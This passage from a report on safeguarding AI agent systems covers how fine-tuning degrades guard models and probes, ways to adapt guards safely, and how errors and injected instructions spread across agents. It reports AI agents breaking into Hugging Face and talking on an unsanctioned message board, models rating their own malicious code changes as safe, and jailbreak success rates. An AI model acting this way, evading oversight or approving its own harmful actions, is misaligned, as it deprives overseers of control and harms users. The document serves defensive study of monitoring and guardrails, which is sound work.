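That was the only one of their 18 main tests in which the share of harmless prompts the probe flagged fell by half or more. In ten tests that share at least doubled, with the largest increase from 1% to 15%, and the probe also caught more harmful prompts. Most of these updates were full model releases, which probably change a model more than a hospital's fine-tuning would.

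Shire and Kim also fine-tuned one model themselves. After training on Alpaca, the probe's false-block rate typically missed its target by a factor of about 1.5. After training on two datasets meant to make the model safer, it missed by a factor of between about 5 and 14. One of these datasets overlapped with the test items, but the other gave a similar result. Training meant to make an agent safer can therefore push its probe's false-block rate further off target than training on harmless tasks.

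None of Shire and Kim's 18 main tests showed a drop in AUC as large as those Duan often saw. Differences between the probes may explain this. Shire and Kim used the best layer for each probe and averaged the activations over many tokens. Duan used six fixed layers, read only the last token and included the fragile probes for private information.

An operator can test for a shifted threshold without new labels. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and estimated the new false-block rate from the mean and spread of the scores. Their test flagged 92% of cases where the rate had changed by at least a factor of two, and cleared 90% of the rest.

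A guard can also read activations without depending on the agent's weights. Jiao and Anderson's guard, TACIT, feeds the agent's trajectory into a separate frozen model and reads that model's activations. Fine-tuning the agent changes the text it writes, but not how the frozen model represents a given text.

The danger is best documented for probes that read the agent's internal activations. Operators will probably need to retest these probes after every fine-tuning. But much of the measured damage was extra false blocks, and the probes were easy to repair.

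### Shared weights

An operator can save memory by running the agent and the guard on one base model with separate LoRA adapters. If W is a weight matrix of the base model, the agent runs on W + Δₐ and the guard on W + Δ_g. Training the agent changes only Δₐ, so the guard's verdicts stay unchanged as long as the software activates only one adapter at a time.

The protection disappears if the team merges the agent's adapter into the base model or if the software fails to switch that adapter off. In either case, the guard runs on W + Δₐ + Δ_g, a combination that nobody trained. Duan's probes suggest that the two mistakes would do similar damage, since big drops were equally common (43%) whether the adapter was merged or loaded separately.

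A guard that writes verdicts may be affected less or more than a probe, so the size of the risk is uncertain. But a guard that runs on merged weights is a different model from the one the team tested, so the team should evaluate it as a new guard, even though nobody meant to change it.

### An unchanged guard in front of a changed agent

Leaving the guard unchanged avoids all of these problems, but it doesn't keep the system as safe as before. An input guard will still miss the same harmful requests, and the fine-tuned agent may now carry out some that it used to refuse.

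Hahm and colleagues put unchanged guards in front of their fine-tuned coding agents. With either Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard, the Llama system refused only 12% of harmful tasks, while the original Llama model had refused 15% with no guard. The Gemini system refused 12% with Llama Guard 3 and 27% with WildGuard, compared with 20% for the original model alone. The guards probably did badly because the tasks involved running risky code, which is unlike most of the text they were trained on. Fine-tuning the agents made the systems depend on the guards for nearly all their refusals, though it didn't cause the guards' weakness.

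In *Multitask Mayhem* (2024), an unchanged Llama Guard 3 was more effective at protecting fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. It lowered the attack success rate in every case where any attacks had succeeded without it. But when attackers presented a harmful request as a task such as translation or classification, between 27.5% and 67.3% of attacks still succeeded.

Fine-tuning also changes the text that an output guard reads, which can cause false alarms. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests, the share of Qwen3 4B's responses that Llama Guard 3 rated harmful rose from 27% to 49%, probably in part because the guard wrongly flagged single-letter answers.

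Refusing to specialise a guard can also lead an operator to remove part of it. Müller asked Microsoft for a full exemption from the self-harm filter because it made psychiatric notes impossible to process. An exemption would let the notes through, but also any dangerous content the filter would have caught in the same workflow. A guard trained on labelled clinical examples, both harmless and harmful, might let the notes through and still catch some of the dangerous content.

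## Ways to adapt a guard without weakening it

A hospital whose guard blocks psychiatric notes can train the guard further while trying to preserve what the guard already does well. The hospital can also leave the weights unchanged and adjust the guard's policy, its threshold or the other guards used with it. Training carries more risk, and Hossain and colleagues propose a method meant to make it safer.

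### A penalty for moving the safety directions

They call the method Fisher-Weighted Safety Subspace Regularization (FW-SSR). Ordinary fine-tuning minimises only the task loss, which is the guard's error on the new examples. FW-SSR adds a penalty that grows as the guard's activations on a fixed set of safety prompts move away from their original values:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty,

penalty = average over safety prompts of Σ ‖F̂ ⊙ U(h(x) − h₀(x))‖².

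The sum runs over the layers the researchers chose. As in their measure of drift, h₀(x) and h(x) are the activations of the original guard and the guard in training, and U picks out the 32 directions of the "safety subspace". F̂ holds one weight per direction, ⊙ multiplies each movement by its weight, and λ sets the overall strength. Movement in any other direction adds no penalty, so in principle the guard can still learn.

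To find the weights, the software projects the safety prompts' activations onto each direction, squares the results and averages them. It then rescales the 32 averages so that their mean is 1. If there were only two directions, with averages of 9 and 1, their weights would be 1.8 and 0.2. The penalty squares each weighted movement, so the same movement would be penalised 81 times as heavily along the first direction as along the second (3.24 against 0.04).

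Hossain and colleagues describe these weights as an estimate of Fisher information, which normally measures how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to a small change. But their formula gives high weight to directions in which activations are large, whether or not a change there would alter a verdict, because it doesn't use output probabilities.

The strength λ depends on whether the two aims conflict. Let s be the cosine similarity between the gradient of the task loss and the gradient of the penalty. It is 1 if the same change to the guard would reduce both, and −1 if they pull in opposite directions. The software computes

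λ_new = λ × (1 − s/2),

keeps the result between 0.0001 and 1, and moves λ 5% of the way towards it:

λ ← 0.95λ + 0.05λ_new.

The whole training loop works like this:

1. Compute U from the original guard, set every direction's weight to 1 and set λ to 0.1.
2. Draw a batch of training examples and a batch of safety prompts.
3. Compute the task loss on the examples. Run the safety prompts through the guard in training and a frozen copy of the original, and compute the penalty.
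4. Adjust the guard's LoRA adapter to reduce the total loss.
5. Every 20 steps, update λ. Every 50 steps, move the unscaled direction weights a tenth of the way towards newly measured values.
6. Repeat from step 2 until training ends.

λ can hardly change in a run this short. Together, the two formulas multiply it by 1 − 0.025s at each change, a factor between 0.975 and 1.025. If a step means one update of the adapter, the run has about 188 steps and λ changes nine times. Even if s were 1 or −1 every time, λ would end at 0.1 × 0.975⁹ ≈ 0.08 or 0.1 × 1.025⁹ ≈ 0.125, so the adaptive part can have done little. If a step means one batch of eight examples, there are 750 steps and 37 changes, and the range widens to 0.04–0.25. Reaching either end would still require the gradients to agree or conflict completely at every change.

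### What FW-SSR achieved

Hossain and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning runs with FW-SSR and scored the guards as before:

| Measure | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | FW-SSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, refusals | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| Llama Guard 3, refusals | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| WildGuard, refusals | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| WildGuard, attack success | 9.2% | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| WildGuard, attack success on physical harm | 0% | 0% | 10% |

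Granite Guardian's recovery, from 0 to 15 refusals in 20 prompts, is too large to be chance. But the published figures don't rule out a numerical fault as the cause of the original collapse, and if that was the cause, repeating the ordinary fine-tuning might also have restored refusals. The other two guards gained only two and three prompts over ordinary fine-tuning, which could easily be chance. Counting refusals is also a poor substitute for measuring a guard's verdicts.

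The internal measures also improved, and Granite Guardian's CKA returned to 0.98. This recovery is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers measured CKA on the same prompts whose representations the penalty had trained the guard to preserve.

WildGuard's attack success rate is based on far more prompts, so its fall below the original 9.2% is probably real. Hossain and colleagues attribute the fall to FW-SSR sharpening the boundary between harmful and harmless. But the penalty is lowest when nothing has moved, so it does not encourage a sharper boundary. The guard may instead have produced less harmful text, which would lower the attack success rate whatever its verdicts were. In the refusal test, 16 of WildGuard's 20 outputs after FW-SSR neither refused nor gave harmful content.

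The new failure on physical harm seems to be a single prompt out of ten. The researchers blame poor coverage of physical harm in their safety prompts, although those prompts include improvised weapons and poisoning. One failure is too little evidence to tell a real weakness from chance.

Hossain and colleagues mention tests that isolate each component's contribution, but they don't publish the results. They also don't report how well the guards learned the new task or how often the guards blocked harmless text. These are serious gaps, because a penalty strong enough to stop a guard from learning anything would also preserve its refusals. FW-SSR is a reasonable idea, but it still needs a test on real verdicts.

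### Methods tested on chat models

Other researchers have developed ways to protect safety during fine-tuning, but they tested the four methods below on chat models, not guards.

The simplest way to adapt a guard without weakening it is to mix safety examples back into the training data, as SafeInstr does. *Unforgotten Safety* cites earlier work in which adding up to 5% safety data was enough, while larger shares made models refuse harmless requests.

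The same paper tests methods from continual learning, which studies how models can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The most reliable, Dark Experience Replay (DER), stores some safety prompts and the original model's raw output scores for them, then penalises the model during fine-tuning for giving different scores. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method that penalises changes to important weights, did much worse, with attacks on the maths-trained model still succeeding 45% of the time.

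*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GuardSpace, which restricts what the adapter can do. A LoRA adapter normally adds BAx to a layer's output for an input x. GuardSpace inserts a matrix P, so that the adapter adds BAPx, and chooses P so that Px = 0 for a sample of harmful prompts. The adapter then can't change the layer's response to those inputs, whatever it learns. Zhang and colleagues found that 200 to 300 harmful prompts were enough to build P.

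*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) freezes the model's weights and learns small edits to its activations. It penalises the part of each edit that lies in directions linked to refusals, much as FW-SSR penalises movement in its safety subspace.

The table compares each method with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on the same harmless data:

| Method | Model and training data | Harmful responses, ordinary → protected | Task accuracy, ordinary → protected |
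|---|---|---|---|
| SafeInstr, tested by Zhang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, school maths | 8.8% → 5.2% | 24.6% → 20.5% |
| DER | LLaMA2-7B, school maths | 66.0% → 0.5% | 24.8% → 22.0% |
| GuardSpace | Llama-2-7B-Chat, school maths | 8.8% → 2.8% | 24.6% → 26.0% |
| RefusalGuard | Llama 3.1 8B, medical questions | 33–38% → 4–5% | 79.2% → 77.5% |

The rows can't be compared with one another, because the models had different safety training and the researchers used different prompts. Zhang and colleagues' main result for GuardSpace is a much larger fall, from 56% to 3.6%, but a tenth of the training examples in that test were harmful.

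RefusalGuard's row shows the combined effect of replacing LoRA and adding a penalty. In another test, Asif and Amiri changed only the strength of the penalty. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 cut attack success from 41% to 12%, while the score for useful work fell only from 78.1% to 77.2%.

Protection can also make a model too cautious. When a tenth of the training data was harmful, the maths model protected by DER refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. In a guard, this would mean more false blocks.

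These methods may not transfer well to guards. A chat model can learn maths without changing which requests it refuses, but a guard that has to stop blocking psychiatric notes must change its judgement of what is harmful. If the guard represents those notes similarly to harmful requests, a method that freezes its response to harmful requests could also prevent the correction. DER looks easier to adapt, because the hospital could store the old guard's scores only for items that the guard judged correctly. None of these studies tested this version.

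A developer could also make a model sturdier before any customer fine-tunes it. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, train chat models so that reward stays high for any nearby model that later fine-tuning might produce. In practice, the training gives extra weight to the model's worst answers. They report that models trained this way lost substantially less safety in later fine-tuning. The method would protect operators who take no precautions of their own, but only if the guard's developer used it.

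### Guards that learned without forgetting

Two studies of guards themselves had more encouraging results, and both trained the guards on labelled data. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly updated a small guard with LoRA as it encountered new kinds of jailbreak. After the last updates, its median F1 score on familiar prompts was 85%, and the score had varied by only about 0.4% across the updates. Llama Guard scored 80% in the same comparison.

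*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard with 1.7 billion parameters that the security company Sangfor uses in its products. Over six rounds, an automated system retrained the guard on three new jailbreak techniques and three new kinds of harmful content. Each round used about 4,000 synthetic items. The mix started with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, and the system then adjusted it to counter the guard's mistakes.

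When the guard had to learn a new harmful topic, such as help with gambling, all the new harmless items were also about that topic. Otherwise, the guard could have done well by flagging every mention of gambling. The hospital could similarly pair harmless notes that record suicidal thoughts with harmful, clinically worded requests for suicide methods.

Ming and colleagues report that the guard learned all six threats and kept its general screening ability. The system handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months without engineers taking over. Some of the researchers work at Sangfor, which has an interest in the result, so an independent test is desirable. Still, this evidence is closer to the hospital's problem than any result from chat models.

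### Changing the policy instead of the weights

Some guards read the operator's written policy along with each item they judge, so the operator can adapt them by editing the policy. Two open guards, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and DynaGuard, work this way. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for such guards, gives gpt-oss-safeguard the policy in a developer message, separate from the conversation it has to judge. It gives DynaGuard the policy as a numbered list of rules, along with a transcript, and DynaGuard answers "PASS" or "FAIL". The hospital could write one rule that allows notes about a patient's suicidal thoughts and another that forbids instructions for self-harm.

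Not every guard can use such a policy. In the tests for *OwlSight* (2026), a monitor for models' written reasoning, Llama Guard 4 accepted a new rule as a custom category, but Qwen3Guard had to use its fixed list. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard keeps its own categories even with a policy in its prompt. An operator who pasted in a policy would still get well-formed verdicts, but they would be based on Qwen3Guard's built-in categories.

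Evidence on accuracy is mixed. In the 14-guard benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, DynaGuard caught 67% of unsafe items, while gpt-oss-safeguard did poorly. Yet gpt-oss-safeguard missed very little when Park and colleagues gave it a detailed policy on passwords and customer data. The hospital can't assume its own policy will work as well. For agents, *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) offers a more relevant test, in which the guard has to decide whether an agent's run violates a written policy. The test contains 59,997 pairs of policies and runs.

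A written policy also takes up context window space and computing time on every check. *RePolicy* (2026), a study of how guards select and apply policies, ran Llama Guard 4 and DynaGuard with context limits of 8,192 and 32,768 tokens, respectively. A policy of 3,000 tokens would leave Llama Guard 4 about 5,200 for the agent's whole run. If the software shortens a long run to fit, it may cut out the harmful step.

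Editing a policy can do as much damage as training, as Park and colleagues showed by deleting a single definition, so a new policy needs the same tests as new weights. However, the operator can undo a bad edit by restoring the old text.

### Thresholds and a second guard

Changing the threshold takes even less work, but it can't change how the guard ranks items by danger. Suppose the guard gives a harmless psychiatric note a score of 0.8 and a harmful request a score of 0.7. Any threshold that lets the note through also lets the request through. Counting Qwen Guard's "controversial" label as safe similarly reduces false blocks but loses much of the guard's recall. A hospital could miss fewer harmful requests by raising the threshold only for text from the psychiatric department.

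Developers can also keep the general guard unchanged and add a specialised one, blocking an item if either guard flags it. On any set of items, the pair misses no more than the better guard would miss alone. If the general guard misses 20% of harmful items and bad training raises the specialised guard's miss rate to 60%, the pair still misses at most 20%. However, developers have to run a second model, and the pair wrongly blocks more items, at a rate that can reach the sum of the two guards' false-block rates.

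The general guard would also keep blocking psychiatric notes. To prevent this, the hospital could ignore the general guard's verdict when the text comes from the psychiatric department and self-harm is the only category flagged. Llama Guard's category codes make this rule possible. The specialised guard would then be the only guard against self-harm content in that department, so it would need especially careful testing. None of the studies above tested this arrangement, so it rests on engineering judgement.

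### Releasing a changed guard

A tuned guard is a new guard, even if it keeps the old name and answers in the same format. The steps below apply equally to a new policy or threshold. Some have better support than others:

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Test the changed guard as if it were new | Evidence: short training runs and policy edits have changed guards' outputs |
| Compare old and new by category | Evidence: recall varies widely between categories |
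| Include harmless items that resemble harmful ones | Some evidence: Sangfor trains its guard on such items |
| Use the same held-out items for both guards | Statistical reasoning |
| Run both guards side by side before switching | Engineering judgement |
| Keep the old version ready | Engineering judgement |

A guard's overall recall can hide a serious weakness on one type of content. In Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, two small guards, EthicalEye and PoliteGuard, had overall recall of 60% and 59%. But EthicalEye caught 78% of sexual content and only 19% of violence, while PoliteGuard caught about 40% of each. A hospital that compared only the overall figures would wrongly treat the two guards as interchangeable.

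The training data must not contain the test items or close copies of them. Each guard should use its own prompt template, and the test should include the parser, because training can change the output's format as well as the verdict. It also helps to set the new guard's threshold so that both guards have the same false-block rate. Otherwise the new guard could appear to miss less harm only because it blocks more overall.

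Giving both guards the same items makes a small decline much easier to detect. Suppose the old guard blocks 255 of 300 harmful items in one category and the new guard blocks 240. If each guard had judged a different sample of 300, two equally good guards would differ by at least that much by chance about 11% of the time. If both judged the same 300, the hospital can look only at the items on which they disagree. Say the old guard alone blocked 20 of these and the new guard alone blocked five. Equally good guards would split at least that unevenly only about 0.4% of the time, so the decline is almost certainly real.

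Testing many categories also produces false alarms. With 20 categories and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, about one will appear to have changed even if none has. The hospital can retest that category with fresh items before rejecting the new guard. Some guards also change their verdicts between runs, as Claude Code's guard did when rerun on the same 24 actions, so the whole comparison is worth repeating.

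Before switching, the hospital can run both guards on live traffic, using the old guard's decisions and only recording the new guard's verdicts. Staff then review the items on which the two disagree. This is a good way to find new false blocks, because nearly all the traffic is harmless. Most of the evidence on misses still has to come from the held-out test, because harmful items are rare in live traffic and staff who review only disagreements don't see the ones that both guards miss.

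To be able to switch back to the old guard, the hospital should keep everything that determined its verdicts, including its weights, prompt template, policy, threshold and parser. If it restored the old weights but kept the new threshold, it would be running a combination that nobody had tested. Staff should practise switching back before they need to, and run canary tests after any switch. They should also decide in advance how large a fall in recall, and in which categories, would make them return to the old guard. Otherwise they may be so relieved that psychiatric notes are no longer blocked that they excuse a rise in misses.

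## How one guard's failure spreads through several agents

Even a well-tested guard lets some harm through, and in a system of several agents, one miss can cause damage elsewhere. Propagation occurs when a harmful or false item passes one guard and later agents treat it as trusted input. In the hospital assistant, the retrieval agent might copy the referral letter's hidden instruction into its summary. The planning agent would then read that instruction as part of the retrieval agent's findings.

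Hossain and colleagues warn that harmful content that gets past a guard can "propagate to downstream agents", and that one compromised guard can expose a whole system. They didn't test this on a live system of several agents. They also argue that a broken guard's garbled output becomes input for later agents, but in most designs it wouldn't, because ordinary software reads the verdict and forwards only the item the guard judged.

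A miss spreads and causes harm only if the next agent accepts the item, no check on the handoff stops it, and the item leads to an action. Suppose an input guard misses 20% of harmful items, the next agent accepts 60% of those, and half of the accepted items lead to a harmful action. Then 6% of the harmful items cause harm (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5). A handoff guard that stopped 80% of what reached it would cut this to 1.2%. (All of these rates are invented.)

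### Agents that accept bad input

A silent fault occurs when a tool returns a wrong result in a reply that looks normal. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked agents to count the records in a 400-record catalogue that met two or three conditions. In the faulty runs, the server might ignore one of the conditions and return the wrong number with the usual success code. Without protection, three frontier models reported a wrong count in 59% to 89% of these runs, and seven open models did so in 74% on average.

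The agents couldn't tell from the number alone that it was wrong, so these rates don't show carelessness. Their behaviour after a warning is more worrying. In one test of the open models, a separate model checked the results of extra consistency queries and told the agent when a count looked suspect, but the agents still reported the count in 77% of the flagged runs. Among the frontier models, a warning cut GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers from 89% to 11%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose slightly, from 59% to 63%.

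Dip and colleagues got more consistent results by taking the decision away from the model. The program that runs the agent's tool calls tested each count with extra queries and withheld any that failed. Wrong answers fell to 1.7% for the open models and to at most 1.4% for each frontier model. However, the method rarely produced right answers, because the agents mostly replied that they couldn't determine the count. This result favours handoff guards that withhold a flagged message over ones that deliver it with a warning, as Claude Code's auto mode does with a subagent's report.

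The study covers faulty data from tools, not harmful content or faults from other agents. A model trained to refuse requests for bomb recipes may still refuse when another agent makes the request, but a wrong dose in a patient summary gives it no such cue. The results are therefore probably a better guide to harms that look like ordinary data than to openly harmful requests.

Agents can also be too quick to believe that somebody has fixed a problem. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which agents noticed a bug in some code but accepted a comment in the code saying that the bug had been corrected. A note saying that a guard had approved a message might have a similar effect, though the researchers didn't test that.

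### Handoffs without a check

OpenAI's Agents SDK runs agent-level guardrails only for the first and last agents, so a developer who relies on them leaves the handoffs in between unchecked. Some developers have one agent review the others' work, but this doesn't reliably stop errors. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), Xie, Zhu and colleagues planted one false statement in the first agent's instructions in six multi-agent frameworks. The statement was an outdated notice about moving a data source. By the end, every agent in five of the six frameworks was repeating or relying on the statement in its output without rejecting it, even in systems with reviewer or quality-assurance roles.

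The set-up probably helped the error spread, because models usually give more weight to system instructions than to documents or tool results. A false statement in a referral letter might not spread as far.

A guard can also only cover the channels the operator knows about. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the evaluator METR, found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. Even guards on every official handoff would have missed those messages.

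### From a bad message to a harmful action

There is less evidence about how often an accepted error leads to a harmful action. Researchers who study how errors spread have mostly scored answers, code and completed tasks.

An instruction that no agent has permission to carry out will fail no matter how many agents accept it. The operator can therefore look for dangerous paths by listing every agent that can change something and tracing whose output it reads, directly or through other agents.

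### How team structure changes the damage

Huang and colleagues made one agent at a time faulty in six systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted mistakes into its messages. The damage differed by structure:

| Structure | How the agents communicate | Average fall in performance |
|---|---|---|
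| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent oversees agents that also talk to each other | 5.5% |
| Flat | Agents exchange messages in both directions | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

(The paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical systems, without explaining the difference.)

Huang and colleagues credit the higher-level agent, which sees several versions of an answer and can discard a bad one. If so, having several agents do the same work may matter more than the hierarchy. They also tested only two systems of each kind, so other differences between the systems could explain part of the gap. The task mattered about as much as the structure, with a fall of 22.6% in code generation and only 4.7% in translation.

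An error spreads further if it starts with an agent whose output many others read. Xie and colleagues tested two frameworks in which a central agent directs several workers. The infection rate was 100% in both frameworks when they planted a false statement in the central agent, but 9.7% and 15.9% when they planted it in a worker.

They model the spread much like an epidemic. Let β be the chance that an agent adopts an error in one round after reading it from one other agent. If it reads the error from k agents, and each has an independent effect, its chance of adopting it is

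1 − (1 − β)ᵏ.

When agents broadcast to one another, an agent that received an error from one source had an estimated 37% chance of adopting it in a given round (β = 0.37). With three sources, the chance rose to about 75%. All three may have copied the same mistake, so agreement among agents is weak evidence that a statement is true. The estimated chance that an agent would drop an error was at most 2.5% per round, which suggests that errors rarely faded without intervention.

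One bad message doesn't usually ruin the outcome, though. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six workflows on questions that require combining facts from several documents. When all the agents that read the shared input received the same false information, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, but it fell by only about 2 to 4 points when a single agent received it.

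These results are compatible with the much wider spread that Xie and colleagues saw. They counted the agents that repeated or relied on an error, while Yu and colleagues counted wrong final answers, and agents can repeat an error without it determining the system's final answer. Some of Yu and colleagues' systems also answered only about a third of the questions correctly to begin with, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

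The choice of measure makes an even larger difference in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports that errors were amplified 17.2 times in teams of independent agents, 7.8 times in teams that debated as equals and 4.4 times in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the agents' logs. The amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times when measured by failed tasks. The log-based figure also didn't significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other factors (p = 0.66). The independent agents never read one another's output, so the 17.2 figure can't describe an error passing from agent to agent.

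When an error spreads, the agent that causes visible damage may not be the one where the error began. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent's function and then tried to identify that agent. Looking only at how much each agent had changed identified the right one 43% of the time, while a method that allowed for changes inherited from earlier agents did so 77% of the time. Adding a guard where the damage appeared may therefore leave the original gap open.

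### One guard at the entrance or one on every handoff

Yu and colleagues found that false information did far more damage when it reached all the agents through their shared input, which supports having a good guard at the entrance. At the 0.4% false-block rate Anthropic measured for auto mode, such a guard would wrongly block only one harmless request in 250. But it can't catch mistakes that agents make during the run or anything that enters later, such as the instruction in the referral letter.

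Guards on every handoff can catch these problems, but false blocks add up. If a long run involves 200 checks with independent errors, the chance of at least one false block is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

A run has 0.8 false blocks on average. If one run in 1,000 contains a harmful message, the operator would see about 800 false blocks for every harmful message. Park and colleagues measured a median time of 0.67 seconds per check for PolicyGuard. At that speed, 200 checks in sequence would also add more than two minutes.

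How much harm a false block does depends on what the software does next. If the agent receives an explanation and tries again, a 55% chance of one interruption may be tolerable. If a block ends the run, more than half of all harmless runs would fail.

Xie and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared ways to contain planted false statements in three frameworks:

| Defence | Final result free of the error | Usable result free of the error | Tokens per such usable result |
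|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own output | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| AGrail, a guardrail that checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Claim-by-claim checks, light | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim-by-claim checks, strict for influential agents | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Claim-by-claim checks, strict for all agents | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

AGrail usually kept the error out of the final result, but it seldom left the system with a usable one. Xie and colleagues' claim-by-claim method splits each message into separate statements, blocks those that contradict facts it has already confirmed, and returns them to the agent for correction. The blocking was essential, since only 3.1% of runs ended free of the error when the researchers kept detection but removed blocking, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

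An independent comparison would be more convincing, because the researchers adapted AGrail themselves and tested it against their own method. Their method also checks for false statements rather than the harmful ones a guard model checks for. Still, a handoff guard could use the same approach to remove one flagged instruction from a patient summary and let the rest through.

Checking every message can limit the damage from errors without making results worse when there are none. Huang and colleagues added an "Inspector", an agent that reads every message and corrects mistakes, to a linear coding system. Inserted errors had cut the system's score from 76.2 to 40.9, and the Inspector raised it to 67.7. Also telling each agent to challenge the others' work raised it to 73.8. With no errors inserted, the system scored 76.4 with the Inspector, so the checks did no measurable harm. Correcting messages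 may have helped because the next agent still received a message it could use.

### Stricter checks before irreversible actions

An operator can also concentrate the strictest checks just before irreversible actions, such as sending an email or making a payment. But stricter checks can block more harmless actions. In Anthropic's launch tests of auto mode, the fast stage alone missed fewer overeager actions than the full two-stage guard, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions instead of 0.4%.

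Suppose 10 of the 200 checks come before irreversible actions. Using the fast stage alone for those 10 checks would cause 0.85 false blocks per run on average, about as many as using the full guard for all 200. For roughly the same disruption, the operator can have either a lower miss rate where a miss matters most or more chances to catch a problem early. Using the fast stage for the 10 checks and the full guard for the other 190 would cause about 1.6 false blocks per run.

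Xie and colleagues' results suggest that strict checks can work when applied selectively. Strictly checking only the influential agents was almost as effective as strictly checking all of them, and it used about half as many tokens. The researchers chose those agents by how many others depended on their output, not by whether their actions were reversible, so the case for focusing on irreversible actions rests mainly on how much harm a mistake could do. A hospital could strictly check both the planning agent's messages and every change to a chart.

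A guard placed just before an action needs the doctor's original request as well as the planning agent's message, because the instruction in the referral letter may have passed through two summaries by then and look like part of the plan.

When the system recovers from a block, it also needs to avoid repeating actions. Dip and colleagues tested a simple defence against faulty replies that sends every tool call twice. This defence repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 for their own method. After a false block, software can safely repeat steps that only read data, but it should check whether a payment or message has already gone through before sending it again.

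## Whether guards and other safeguards fail together

A second guard, whether on a handoff or just before an irreversible action, helps only when it blocks something that the first guard missed. Engineers use the term defence in depth for combining several protections so that the system should stay safe even if some of them fail. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles. It is less clear how much each extra layer adds, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) remarks that nobody specifies this even though everyone recommends layers.

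### The arithmetic of two layers

Two layers are independent if a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other. If two independent layers each miss 10% of harmful items, the second misses 10% of what the first lets through, so 1% of harmful items pass both.

More items get through if the two layers tend to miss the same ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact share that both miss when they read the same items. With miss rates p₁ and p₂, it is

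p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the layers' misses. It is 0 for independent layers and 1 for layers that always miss the same items. For two layers that each miss 10%, a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, so 5.5% of harmful items pass both. The second layer stops 45% of what the first one misses, compared with 90% if the layers were independent.

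Misses can be correlated even if the layers have no flaw in common, because some items are hard for any guard. Suppose one in ten harmful items is hard, and each of two guards misses 73% of the hard items and 3% of the others. Each guard then misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both guards miss about 5.4% of all harmful items (0.1 × 0.73² + 0.9 × 0.03²), almost the same as if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

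A low correlation can also understate how much two guards' failures overlap when their miss rates differ. If one guard misses 10% of harmful items and the other misses 50%, their correlation can't exceed 0.33. At that value, the weaker guard misses everything the stronger one misses, so adding it catches no more harmful items.

### Why model-based layers miss the same items

Guards from different developers may share a base model. According to *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), AI2's WildGuard and another team's MD-Judge are both fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B. If Mistral-7B represents some kind of harmful request poorly, both guards may have inherited the weakness.

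Training data can also give guards a common weakness. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that guards trained on similarly skewed data shared a weakness that guards trained on more varied data largely lacked.

Even two unrelated guards can fail together if both read the same misleading text. In the hospital assistant, the referral letter might contain a false statement that the patient has agreed to share the chart. A guard on the first handoff and a guard on the email tool could both accept it. Claude Code's auto mode reduces this risk by removing tool results and the agent's own words from the guard's input.

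The overlap may be greatest when a model checks its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate actions for risk or correctness, either in a new conversation, where the action was part of the user's message, or in the conversation where the model had just taken it. Models often rated the same action as safer in the second case. In one test, this made them five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a malicious instruction.

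The bias came mainly from the layout of the conversation, and it was strongest for actions that the model had actually generated. Telling a model that it had written the code was not enough to cause the bias. An operator who uses one model as both agent and guard should therefore at least run the guard in a separate conversation. The operator should also test the guard on the agent's own actions, because prepared examples can make the guard look better than it is.

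### Shared errors in general models

Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models. Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same pattern in language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or architecture, and between more accurate models.

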